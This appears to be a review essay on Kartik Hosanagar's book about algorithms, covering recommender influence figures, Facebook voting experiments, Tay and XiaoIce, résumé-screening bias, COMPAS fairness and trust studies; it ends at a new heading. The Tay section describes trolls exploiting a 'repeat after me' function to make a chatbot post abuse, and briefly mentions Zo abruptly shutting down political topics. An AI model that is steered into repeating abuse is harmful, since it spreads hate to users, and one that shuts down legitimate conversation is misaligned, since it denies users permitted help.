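# Kartik Hosanagar's "A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence" (2019): its argument and reception

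## The book and its claim that algorithms shape our choices

*A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence* is a book for general readers about the computer programs that recommend, rank and decide things on people's behalf. Its author, Kartik Hosanagar, is a professor at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Viking published the book in March 2019 with the subtitle *How Algorithms Are Shaping Our Lives and How We Can Stay in Control*. Hosanagar argues that both code and data shape how these programs behave, that programs which learn from data are harder to predict, and that the people they affect should have some rights over them.

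Hosanagar has a doctorate in management science and information systems from Carnegie Mellon University, has co-founded four companies and holds a chair in technology and digital business at Wharton. He has studied online recommendations for years, and the book's argument begins with them.

The book has three parts. "The rogue code" includes chapters on free will and unanticipated consequences. "Algorithmic thinking" explains how programmers write algorithms, how artificial intelligence developed, how machine learning works and how psychology relates to it. "Taming the code" covers trust, control and transparency, and ends with a proposed bill of rights. In the introduction, which Wharton Magazine printed, Hosanagar asks why algorithms behave in unpredictable, biased and sometimes harmful ways, when people should use them given this behavior, and how individuals and society can influence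 what algorithms do to them.

An algorithm is a series of steps for getting something done; Hosanagar's example is an omelette recipe. In older software a programmer writes out every step, while in machine learning the programmer supplies examples and the program finds patterns in them, such as which viewers tend to like the same films. A recommender is a program that picks a few items for a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. Amazon's "Customers who bought this item also bought" list and most of the Netflix home page are examples. Search engines and social media feeds do a similar job by ranking results and posts.

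### The free-will argument

The opening chapter, available in MetaStellar's *Free Will in an Algorithmic World*, follows a university student named Tai through one morning. A sleep-tracking app wakes him at 7:18. Facebook shows him an article about robot vacuum cleaners, which he forwards to his girlfriend, Kate. His mother sends him an article about moving in together, which she found while searching Google for housewarming gifts. He and Kate have already quarreled over another recommended article on the subject, which advised couples to have an exit strategy. Tai has a job interview that day. He heard about the job from Samantha, a friend he first met through Tinder and contacted after LinkedIn reminded him of her work anniversary. In the Uber, he diagrams these causes and wonders how much of his situation he owes to software.

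Each app made some next step a little more likely, but none decided that Tai should take this job or argue with Kate. Hosanagar claims that such small effects add up to a large one over a lifetime. Chance events have always affected people in this way, and a missed bus or a neighbour's remark can lead to a marriage. In Tai's case, though, a handful of companies deliberately shape the odds for their own reasons.

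Hosanagar then gives figures that reviewers and interviewers have repeated since. Recommendations lead to 80 percent of the hours people stream on Netflix and, by some estimates, to nearly 35 percent of Amazon's sales. Algorithms also initiate most matches on dating apps. He concludes that many people have less freedom of choice than they believe, and offers two reasons.

One way algorithms shape our choices is through design that exploits impulses. An employee with a big meeting the next day sees a notification that a friend has tagged her on Facebook. She opens it for a minute, scrolls, follows a link to YouTube, accepts the next suggested video, and finds that it is one in the morning. Notifications and game-like rewards take advantage of people's wish for social approval and their difficulty resisting immediate pleasure.

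The other reason is that users never see most of their options. Someone who picks a hotel or a book online makes the final decision, but by Hosanagar's estimate the software has already excluded 99 percent of the alternatives. A longer excerpt, ThePrint's *Netflix, Tinder, Amazon all have automated algorithms*, adds that about a third of clicks on Google go to the first result and fewer than a tenth go to results outside the top ten. At the time, Facebook had on average about 1,500 posts it could show a user each time they opened it.

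These two reasons are not equally strong. The employee who stays up until one acts against her own judgement, which would be a loss of control under most accounts of free choice. Hidden options are a less clear case, since every bookshop leaves out most of the books in print, and Hosanagar grants that people are usually glad to skip inferior options. He also treats free will as a practical question rather than a metaphysical one. Speaking to Knowledge at Wharton, he asked, "Are you making the final choice?", and answered that people do have free will "at some level", though with less independence than they suppose.

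### The 2012 Facebook experiment

The chapter's experimental evidence comes from Facebook. Hosanagar writes that the company altered its news feed in 2012 so that some users saw more "hard news", and counted how many people clicked an "I voted" button on election day. He reports self-declared turnout of 64 percent in the control group and 67 percent among users with the altered feed, and notes that smaller margins often decide elections.

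According to Techdirt's *Facebook's Ability To Influence The Election* (2014), the Facebook data scientist Lada Adamic described this experiment in two public talks and said that her colleague Solomon Messing had adjusted the feeds of 1.9 million users. Facebook later took down a video about the experiment, after a journalist began asking questions. The 64 and 67 percent figures probably come from the talks, because Messing's own account has different numbers.

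That account is *Social News and Civic Engagement*, a chapter on Messing's website. From 26 August 2012, Facebook slightly boosted posts linking to news sites in the feeds of 1.12 million users and left the feeds of 560,000 others unchanged. After the election, it invited three-quarters of the adults among them to take a survey. One percent responded, about 8,300 from the boosted group and 4,000 from the control group. Those with the boosted feed had seen about 40 percent more public-affairs stories in their top three slots. In the boosted group, 70.9 percent of respondents said they had voted, compared with 68.9 percent in the control group. The gap was therefore two points, not three, and was based on survey answers rather than button clicks. A gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in forty. Messing calls the evidence "highly preliminary" and warns that the true effect may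 be much smaller.

People tend to overstate how often they vote because voting is respectable. Random assignment partly solves this problem, since the difference between the two groups is still informative if both exaggerate equally. But the extra news may have changed how much people exaggerated. Someone who has read about an election for ten weeks may be more embarrassed to admit to not voting, and survey answers alone can't be used to distinguish this effect from a real increase in turnout. The low response rate is another weakness. Respondents used Facebook more and were more political than people who ignored the invitation, although the boost did not make people noticeably more likely to respond.

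An earlier Facebook experiment had a better measure. *Facebook Boosts Voter Turnout* (Kiderra, 2012) reports that more than 60 million users saw an election-day message on the site in 2010. Researchers compared Facebook's data with public voting records and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, estimated that the message brought out 340,000 extra voters, or roughly six for every thousand people who saw it. The two results are not strictly comparable, because this experiment tested a banner rather than a reordered feed, but the 2010 figure makes a rise of two or three points look high.

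Hosanagar's comparison with election margins also depends on the additional voters leaning to one side, because higher turnout would not otherwise change a result. Messing found no significant change in feelings towards Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, though respondents without a party moved somewhat towards Democratic positions on policy.

### What the 80 and 35 percent figures measure

A purchase "originates" from a recommendation when the buyer arrived by clicking on one, whether or not the recommendation caused the purchase. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, give the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, notices a winter hat beside them and clicks. Many such shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway, but counting clicks attributes any purchases they make to the recommender.

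To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues used nine months of browsing logs from 2.1 million people, in which about 30 percent of visits to Amazon's product pages came through recommendations. They looked for products that had a sudden jump in visitors while direct demand for the item recommended next to them stayed flat, and found more than 4,000. Suppose a novel is in the news one week, but direct demand for the cookbook recommended beside it doesn't change. The recommender caused any extra clicks from the novel to the cookbook. Sharma and colleagues estimated that at least 75 percent of the recommendation traffic would probably have occurred without recommendations, so the recommender caused at most roughly 7.5 percent of all product-page visits. They cite a randomised experiment on a Latin American shopping site that found an increase of 5 to 9 percent.

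Those are page views, and Hosanagar's figure is about sales. He had measured sales himself in a field experiment on a large retailer's site, reported in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017). Shoppers who saw "people who purchased this item also purchased" suggestions bought about 5 percent more than shoppers who saw none. Suggestions based on what other people had viewed raised purchases by under 1 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. The paper cites a 2008 source for Amazon's 35 percent, so the number was more than ten years old when the book came out.

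The 80 percent figure for Netflix has a similar history. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) still take it from a 2015 paper and count any title on the home page as a recommendation. By that definition, a viewer who opens Netflix to watch a particular new series and finds it on the home page has followed a recommendation.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), by Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, is a better guide to the share of choices that recommendations cause. They fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million American users and checked its predictions against a randomised experiment. In the model, engagement would fall by 16 percent if the home page showed random titles, by 12 percent if it showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 4 percent if Netflix went back to the kind of algorithm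 it used ten years earlier. Random titles are still suggestions, so the 16 percent measures the value of choosing suggestions well and excludes any effect of making suggestions at all.

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why a person who gets a recommendation for a title is so much more likely to watch it than an average user who does not. Existing taste accounted for 51.3 percent of the difference. Targeting, which means showing a title to the people a suggestion influences most, accounted for 41.9 percent, and mere exposure for the remaining 6.8 percent. Most of the researchers worked for Netflix, which has an interest in the answer, but few outsiders could have run the analysis.

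The headline percentages therefore overstate the algorithms' influence several times over. The remaining effect is still large for companies of this size. The targeting result supports Hosanagar's argument better than the 80 percent figure does, because it shows a system finding the people whose choices it can change. Viewing data cannot establish whether changing those choices overrides people's preferences or serves them.

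### Popular items and a narrower market

Hosanagar's research concerns how recommendations affect a market as a whole. Fleder and Hosanagar (2008), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, argued that the most common recommender design could push customers towards hits, although many people expected recommenders to lead them to obscure items that suited them better. This design, collaborative filtering, suggests what similar users chose and uses no information about the items themselves. A popular album therefore appears on many "also bought" lists, sells more copies, and so appears on more lists, while an album that hardly anyone has bought appears on hardly any, however good it is.

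They reduced this to a model with two products, white and black. Each customer takes the shop's recommendation with probability *r*, and otherwise buys white with probability *p*. The shop always recommends whichever product is ahead, so the chance that the next customer buys white is *p*(1 − *r*) + *r* while white leads and *p*(1 − *r*) while black leads. If *p* is 0.90 and *r* is 0.25, white's long-run share rises from 90 percent to about 93. If *p* is 0.55 and *r* is 0.75, early luck decides whether white ends up with 89 percent of the market or 14 percent, so a strong recommender can make the product that fewer people wanted the market leader.

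Pandora, the music service, instead described each song by more than 150 musical attributes, such as rhythm and instrumentation, and suggested songs similar to those a listener had liked. Because it did not use sales, it could suggest an unknown song as easily as a hit. Hosanagar told Knowledge at Wharton that Spotify and Netflix had since combined the two approaches.

An invented example shows how every listener can discover something new while the market narrows. Five people each play ten songs a week. Two play only artist A, one plays only B, one plays only C and one plays only D. A service then suggests one new artist to each person, who gives that artist four of the ten plays. The collaborative filter suggests the most-played artist the person has not tried. The fans of B, C and D all get A, and both fans of A get B, which wins a tie with C and D. The attribute-based recommender suggests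 artists that sound similar, and in this example A sounds like B, and C like D.

| Invented example: plays per week | No recommender | Collaborative filter | Attribute-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist A | 20 | 24 | 16 |
| Artist B | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Artist C | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Artist D | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Artists each person hears | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The Gini coefficient, which Hosanagar uses in his research, is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few account for almost all sales. The collaborative filter and the attribute-based recommender both double the number of artists each person hears. With the collaborative filter, people discover the same artists, so A and B gain at the expense of C and D. The attribute-based system spreads discoveries across more artists, but it would not if most artists sounded like A.

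Lee and Hosanagar tested the idea on 1.14 million visitors to a retailer's Canadian site during two weeks of August 2013. The retailer randomly assigned a tenth of its visitors to each of two collaborative filters and showed a control group no recommendations. Sales became more concentrated under both filters. Under the purchase-based filter, the best-selling subcategory's share of sales went from 2.2 to 5.6 percent. Obscure items sold more than before, but popular ones gained more, so the obscure items' share of the market fell. The evidence on individual shoppers is weaker. Lee and Hosanagar found that shoppers explored more widely in some departments, including films, but found no consistent pattern across the store, perhaps because most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks.

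Newer recommenders favour hits less. In an experiment covering 8.5 million people in early 2025, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on a frozen version of its recommender for 60 days while another group received every improvement. Aridor and colleagues found that the improvements moved viewing away from the top 5 percent of titles and towards moderately popular ones. A standard index of concentration fell by 1.2 percent, and viewing hours rose by 0.37 percent. The retail experiment compared recommendations with none at all, so the two results are compatible. Fleder and Hosanagar had noted that a recommender can spread sales more widely when it replaces something even more biased towards hits, such as a best-seller list. The Netflix result suggests that the bias weakens as engineers learn to get more out of sparse data. But the least-watched half of the catalogue gained almost nothing,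 because too few people watch those titles for even the improved system to learn much about them.

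## Code, data and users: why algorithms surprise their makers and show bias

The book's introduction opens with Yuan Zhang, a young woman in Shenzhen who trades poems with her friend XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in China in 2014 with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. According to the extract in Wharton Magazine, XiaoIce attracted more than 40 million followers, and about a quarter of them told it they loved it. In March 2016 Microsoft released a similar bot, Tay, on Twitter for young Americans. Tay was soon posting that Hitler was right and that feminists should burn in hell, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Hosanagar asks how two such similar programs from the same company could turn out so differently.

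Hosanagar explains algorithms' behavior with psychology's distinction between nature and nurture. An algorithm's "nature" is the code that engineers write, and its "nurture" is the data it learns from. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the chatbots XiaoIce and Tay differed mainly in nurture. XiaoIce imitated the way people converse, while Tay picked up the way people were talking to it, and many of them were trying to trip it up. Nature also played a part, since Tay's programmers could have ruled out certain statements and topics. Hosanagar expects nurture to matter more as machine learning replaces hand-written rules.

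### What went wrong with Tay

Microsoft gave the press two explanations. In a statement quoted in Fortune (Ingram, 2016), the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016).

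There was certainly a coordinated effort to flood Tay with racist and misogynistic language. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) describes a post on 4chan, a message board popular with trolls, that urged people to do this. Many used a built-in "repeat after me" function, which made Tay post whatever a user typed. A 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database looked through Tay's 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words, which Tay could repeat without learning anything.

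Other tweets are harder to explain. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum infers from this that the bot had absorbed the trolls' language. Smerity disagrees in *TayAndYou*, a post on a machine learning blog, having found that many of the replies that attracted most attention were almost exact repeats of older text, including one from a month earlier. Smerity concluded that Microsoft had trained Tay on toxic material before the launch, and also suspected that Tay never learned from its conversations. This suspicion is a guess, since Microsoft had given no details of the model. The Gervais reply is consistent with either account.

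Tay's lack of a word filter is easier to establish. Chatbots usually have a list of words they may not repeat, such as "Hitler" or "genocide", but Spokane Public Radio reported that Tay apparently had none. Smerity thought a filter would have caught most of the worst cases, though the bot would still have produced insults.

Hosanagar writes that Tay's algorithm "took on a life of its own" and did something none of its programmers expected, but the evidence indicates that a copying function, unfiltered text and a crowd of hostile users caused most of the damage. Nobody could have predicted the sentence about Gervais, but a bot that repeats strangers' words on Twitter was always likely to repeat abuse, as the game developer Zoë Quinn pointed out at the time. By the book's own account, Microsoft had expected some users to try to trip it up. Hosanagar also describes Tay as having an aggressive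 "personality". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* objects to similar language in the headlines, because the program could recognise "Holocaust" as a noun and link it to other words without knowing anything about the event.

### How XiaoIce chose its words

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues at Microsoft (2018), describes the other chatbot in the comparison, which combines hand-written rules with learning. When a message arrives, XiaoIce fills in missing context, for example by replacing "him" with a singer's name, and labels the user's topic, intention and mood. It searches a database of earlier exchanges for up to 400 possible replies, while a neural network drafts up to 20 more. A ranking program picks a reply that suits both the conversation and XiaoIce's persona. If no candidate is usable, XiaoIce uses a line from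 its editors.

By 2018, 70 percent of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. It drew on what its users said, just as Tay was supposed to, which weakens Hosanagar's explanation. A clearer difference is that Microsoft cleaned XiaoIce's data, removing inappropriate content and personal information and keeping only exchanges that fitted the persona. The designers based that persona on a study of millions of users' conversations, in which they marked people as "desired" if they did not swear or bully. Most of the desired users were young women, so XiaoIce became an affectionate 18-year-old. Zhou and colleagues describe the 2018 version, so some of these checks may be newer than Tay.

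Filtering probably did the most to separate the two bots, yet it is hard to place in Hosanagar's scheme. Engineers write the filter, which makes it nature, but it determines what the system learns from, which is nurture.

### Users as a third factor

In *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?*, Hosanagar and Miller (2020) attribute the results of algorithmic systems to the data, the logic of the algorithm, and the way people interact with both. Their main example is a 2015 study by Facebook researchers of 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics. The researchers measured how much of the news at each stage came from the other political side.

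| Share of news from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If random Facebook users had shared it | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
| Displayed by the news feed algorithm | 22% | 34% |
| Clicked by the user | 21% | 30% |

For liberals, almost all of the narrowing came from their choice of friends. For conservatives, friends and clicks both mattered, and the algorithm accounted for one point out of ten. Hosanagar and Miller acknowledge that Facebook had an interest in this result, but they cite an independent study of web browsing that also found that people's own habits played a larger role than algorithms.

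Adding users as the third factor improves the account of Tay because it includes the role of the 4chan campaign. However, user behaviour and data overlap, so the factors do not divide blame neatly. Hosanagar and Miller count the articles that friends share as data, although people chose those friends and the friends chose the articles. Similarly, a troll's tweet is user behaviour when he posts it and becomes data if the bot learns from it. The three factors are more useful as a checklist of places to intervene, such as the training text, the filter or the rules for users.

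### The predictability-resilience paradox

Hosanagar also argues that making algorithms perform better makes them less predictable. In an invented example, a programmer writes a rule that blocks every message containing "free money" as spam. Anyone who knows the rule can predict what the filter will do, but a spammer gets past it by writing "fr3e m0ney". A second programmer instead gives a learning system a million messages that people have marked as spam or not. This filter catches the new spelling because such messages resemble old spam in other ways. But it also blocks a charity's appeal, and its programmer can't predict which other messages it will block.

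In *As machines become more intelligent, they also become unpredictable*, an extract from the book, Hosanagar describes what he calls the predictability-resilience paradox. If designers write explicit rules, the system is predictable but fails on problems they did not prepare it for. Letting it learn from messy real-world data instead makes it resilient but unpredictable.

Hosanagar's main example is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. It learned from more than 30 million moves by expert players and then played millions of games against itself. In March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 was so odd that one commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room briefly and took nearly fifteen minutes to respond. Fan Hui, a European champion who had already lost to the program, said he had never seen a human play such a move, and later called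 it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game. Hosanagar stresses that its developers could not have programmed the move or understood it.

The argument conflates three properties that can occur separately. An output is surprising if people did not expect it, and unexplained if nobody can say why the system produced it. A system is unreliable if it often fails at its task. Move 37 was surprising and, according to Hosanagar, unexplained, but AlphaGo was very reliable, and a spectator who couldn't guess its next move could still have expected it to win. Tay's copied tweets were easy to explain, yet the bot was useless for its purpose. A résumé screener that always marks women down would stop surprising anyone who had studied a few hundred of its decisions, but it would still do harm.

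Go is also an odd example of resilience, since the rules never change and both players can see the whole board. AlphaGo did not have to cope with anything like the messy data in Hosanagar's definition. In *Freedom under algorithms*, an article about software that manages workers, Donoghue (2025) credits Hosanagar with the paradox and repeats his account of AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games. It beat the original by 100 games to none, and commentators called its moves "alien". That strangeness came from a very long search for ways to win, which happened to lead away from human habits, and cannot have come from messy human data.

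Donoghue uses the paradox to argue that people choose freely only if they can reasonably foresee what their choices will lead to. A diner who orders the healthiest dish and always receives a random one is not choosing what to eat. Donoghue argues that drivers and couriers are in a similar position when an adaptive system sets their pay and can close their accounts. British couriers said in interviews that platforms had deactivated them "for no reason". In a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers, two out of three had lost access to their accounts, at least temporarily.

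These reports show that workers can't predict the software, but not that machine learning is the cause. A company could close the account of every driver whose rating drops below 4.6 and keep the threshold secret. Drivers would find the closures just as random, although a programmer could write the rule in one line. Donoghue is more persuasive on the difference between explaining a decision and predicting one. A platform might correctly tell a driver that three more trips last Friday would have earned a £75 bonus, but the driver still can't plan for next Friday because the formula may have changed by then.

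The choice between predictability and resilience is also less stark than Hosanagar suggests. Zhou and colleagues faced the same trade-off with XiaoIce. Its stored replies were good but covered only popular topics, so Microsoft added a neural network that could respond on any subject. But XiaoIce looks up a forecast when asked about the weather, because a network trained only on conversation tends to answer "sunny" or "rainy" more or less at random. Designers can use fixed rules where mistakes matter and rely on learning when they want variety. Tay's successor, Zo, shows a drawback of relying heavily on rules. IEEE Spectrum reports that it shut down conversations about politics and religion, and if a user persisted, it left with lines such as "im better than u bye".

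### How a résumé screener learns discrimination

Hosanagar said in WhoWhatWhy's *The Frightening Rise of Algorithms* that engineers are very unlikely to write a rule that rejects women. The bias usually comes from the data. A company gives the system records of past applicants, including who was interviewed, hired and promoted, and uses it to find more people like those who succeeded. If managers used to favour men, the system learns to favour them too.

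Deleting the gender column does not remove this bias. Suppose that 100 men and 100 equally qualified women applied to a company, and that managers hired 20 of the men and 10 of the women. Forty of the women, and none of the men, mentioned a women's sports team on their résumés. Managers hired 4 of those 40 women, or 10 percent, and 26 of the other 160 applicants, or about 16 percent. A system trained on these records without the gender column will still link the sports team to a lower chance of being hired, and will mark down the next applicant who mentions one.

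Amazon built a screening tool of this kind and found that it rejected women more often than men with similar qualifications. Hosanagar credits Amazon with testing the tool and deciding not to use it, but suspects that many other employers run similar software without checking. He says engineers tend to measure accuracy, but a screener can be very accurate at predicting whom biased managers would have hired.

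Even a company that tests its algorithm for bias may miss other problems. Facebook once employed editors to choose its trending stories, and critics accused them of favouring the left. The company replaced them with an algorithm and tested it for political bias. The algorithm passed that test but then spread fake news, which nobody had thought to test for.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

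COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Courts in Florida and elsewhere have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the share labelled high-risk (the false positive rate) was nearly twice as high for black defendants as for white ones.

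Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Narayanan (2025) agrees in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that COMPAS meets this standard, which statisticians call calibration. An invented example shows how both sides could be right.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
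|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Get a high-risk label | 500 | 200 |
| Get the label and reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Get the label and do not reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Share of labelled people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| Share of reoffenders who get the label | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 60 of 800, or 7.5% |

The label is equally trustworthy in both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get it. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders who get the label, and *v* the share of labelled people who reoffend. The false positive rate is then

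*c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that catches the same share of reoffenders in each, and whose high-risk label is right equally often in each, must have different false positive rates for the two groups. The only exceptions are a tool that catches nobody and one that never labels anyone wrongly. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. A designer can equalise the false positive rates, but then the label will be right more often in one group than in the other, or the tool will miss a larger share of reoffenders in one of them.

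This result complicates Hosanagar's use of the case. He presents COMPAS as an algorithm that went rogue, mainly because of its data, but the gap ProPublica found could appear even in a tool with faultless code and accurate records. The data may still be at fault, because courts and police do not observe every crime and a score has to learn from arrests or convictions. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, *p* is too high for them, and a calibrated score reproduces the error.

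Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the argument over error rates has crowded out a more basic one about whether courts should detain people for crimes they have not committed. Courts would still have been using COMPAS to do this if it had treated both groups alike, and some people think the practice is unjust whatever the error rates are.

### Whether algorithms are less biased than people

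Despite these cases, Hosanagar calls himself a believer in algorithms. He told Knowledge at Wharton that studies show algorithms are on average less biased than people, and that their bias is easier to fix in the long run. In the book's introduction, he makes the first claim only for "well-designed" algorithms.

That condition matters because his own account of résumé screening suggests that a system trained on managers' decisions will be about as biased as the managers. A system trained on outcomes could do better. If a bank's staff wrongly thought one group was bad at repaying loans, repayment records would show their mistake, although only for the people who got loans. Whether an algorithm beats human judgement depends on what it learned from and whom it replaces, so an average over all algorithms is a poor guide to any particular one.

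Human bias is also harder to measure because, as Narayanan notes, human decisions are scattered and poorly recorded, while bias in a central automated system is fairly easy to quantify. This difference may make algorithms look worse than they are when compared with people. The relative ease of measuring bias in algorithms also supports Hosanagar's case for audits.

But low bias is a weak standard, because choosing applicants by lottery would also pass a bias audit. Narayanan observes that companies selling hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a program that assesses video interviews, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

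The evidence on fixing bias is mixed. Once engineers have a remedy, they can apply it to every later decision, which no employer can do with a thousand recruiters. Narayanan gives a few examples of fixes, including a change to Facebook's ad targeting and British police revising a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He adds that none of them would have happened without public scrutiny and legal pressure, and that in most cases no such technical fix was available. He also lists Amazon's screener, but Amazon abandoned it, so that case is better evidence that a company can detect bias than that it can remove it. The programming would be the easier part of fixing COMPAS, because someone would first have to decide which kind of error matters more and who should bear it, which Narayanan argues is a political choice.

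Hosanagar thinks the greatest danger of biased algorithms is their scale. He says a prejudiced judge may affect 200 or 300 people, while an algorithm used in every courtroom could affect millions. But those millions would otherwise have faced human judges, so the number alone does not make the algorithm worse. The algorithm differs from those judges because its mistakes all fall on the same people. Similarly, an applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter may do well with the next, but if every employer buys the same screening software, it will reject the same applicants everywhere.

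Uniformity also makes a fault quicker to correct, if somebody notices it. People who can't challenge a decision have little chance of exposing a fault. In the 2010s the Dutch government used an automated system to look for welfare fraud. Narayanan counts it among the systems that accused people, often based on flawed data, without giving them a way to appeal. The resulting scandal forced the prime minister and the whole cabinet to resign in 2021.

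## Trust, transparency and the algorithmic bill of rights

Hosanagar thinks people should not give up on algorithms because of such faults. He believes algorithms usually decide better than people do, and he worries that useful ones will go unused. In a March 2019 interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *In new book, Wharton prof shows how Facebook, Amazon, and Netflix algorithms*, he said that people forgive an algorithm's failures less readily than a human's, and will abandon an autonomous system after one mistake. He expects them to trust a system more if they have some control over it and some idea of how it works. He calls for both in the book's closing proposal, an algorithmic bill of rights.

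### Why people abandon algorithms that work

His point about forgiveness matches experiments at Wharton. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how successful past business students had been, using eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model used the same facts. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Then everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

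Among participants who saw both the model's predictions and their own, the model was off by 23 percentile points on average and the participants by 27. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, while seeing their own larger errors did not deter people from relying on their own judgement. The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, where their errors were almost twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

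These results support Hosanagar's claim that people are harder on algorithms than on other people. They don't show that one mistake is enough to destroy trust, because participants had seen ten or fifteen predictions. People also don't dislike machines from the start, since most participants who knew nothing about the model's record chose to rely on it.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested whether giving people some control over an algorithm would reduce their aversion to it. Participants predicted high-school students' results in a maths test, knowing that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. They could use their own predictions or the model's, and some of those who chose the model could adjust its predictions.

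| What people could do with the model's predictions | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Laboratory: change nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory: move each by up to 10 points | 76% |
| Laboratory: replace 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Online: change nothing | 47% |
| Online: move each by up to 10 points | 71% |
| Online: move each by up to 5 points | 71% |
| Online: move each by up to 2 points | 68% |

People who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions, because more of them used it. They wanted some control over the model, but the amount mattered little to them.

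Driverless lifts are a popular example of the same effect. According to WLRN (2015), the automatic lift dates from about 1900, but the public took more than fifty years to feel comfortable in one. A recorded voice and a big red stop button helped to calm passengers. The button may not have been the only cause of the change. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the usual story is that a strike in 1945 forced the adoption of automatic lifts.

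Unlike a lift's stop button, which gives a passenger real power, a two-point adjustment changes almost nothing, yet it still persuaded people to accept the algorithm. A company could therefore use a token control to gain acceptance for a bad algorithm as easily as for a good one. Common Dreams' *The Privacy Debate Reveals How Big Tech's "Transparency and User Control" Arguments* (2021) makes a similar complaint about social media, where users can "tinker at the edges" but have no say over the systems that remove posts or choose advertisements. The experiments also gave control only to the people making predictions, not to the students whose results they were predicting. A defendant or job applicant is in the same position as those students.

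### Kizilcec's grading experiment

Explanations have a less consistent effect on trust. In *We Need Transparency in Algorithms, But Too Much Can Backfire*, Hosanagar and Jair describe how students of the Stanford professor Clifford Nass found out in 2013 that one teaching assistant had marked more leniently than another. Nass corrected the marks with a simple statistical model and emailed the class a full explanation, but more complaints followed, some angrier than before.

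Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), turned this episode into an experiment with 103 people on an online course. They had written essays, graded their own work and graded one another's. An algorithm then adjusted the peer grades, and each student received the result with one of three randomly assigned explanations:

- **Low transparency (39 students):** one sentence, which gave the grade and said it came from the student's peers.
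- **Medium (34 students):** a paragraph saying that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the peers' bias and accuracy, including how harsh or easy they were as graders.
- **High (30 students):** the same paragraph, plus each peer's original grade and the adjustments that led to the final one.

Students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6 and counted students as disappointed if their grade was more than two points below the grade they had given themselves.

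| Average trust score (0 to 6) | Disappointed | Not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium transparency | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High transparency | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students who read the one-sentence message, those disappointed with their grade trusted the system much less than the others did. This gap disappeared among students who read the paragraph, but returned among those who also saw the extra figures. Students who got roughly the grade they expected reported similar trust whatever they read, presumably because they had no reason to study the explanation.

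Hosanagar told Knowledge at Wharton that students trusted the grade more when it came with an explanation, but this was true only of disappointed students and only for the shorter explanation. Hosanagar and Jair write that medium transparency raised trust "significantly", but Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed and satisfied students at each level, and did not directly compare disappointed students who read the paragraph with those who read one sentence. The study had 103 people in six groups, about 17 in each, so the averages are rough. The paragraph also told students that the system corrected for harsh graders, and Kizilcec suggests that this assurance of fairness may have been necessary for the effect.

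Trust is also a poor measure of whether an explanation protects people. A lender's reassuring explanation of an unfair formula could leave borrowers who believe it worse off than those who stay suspicious.

### Explanations for the public or access for auditors

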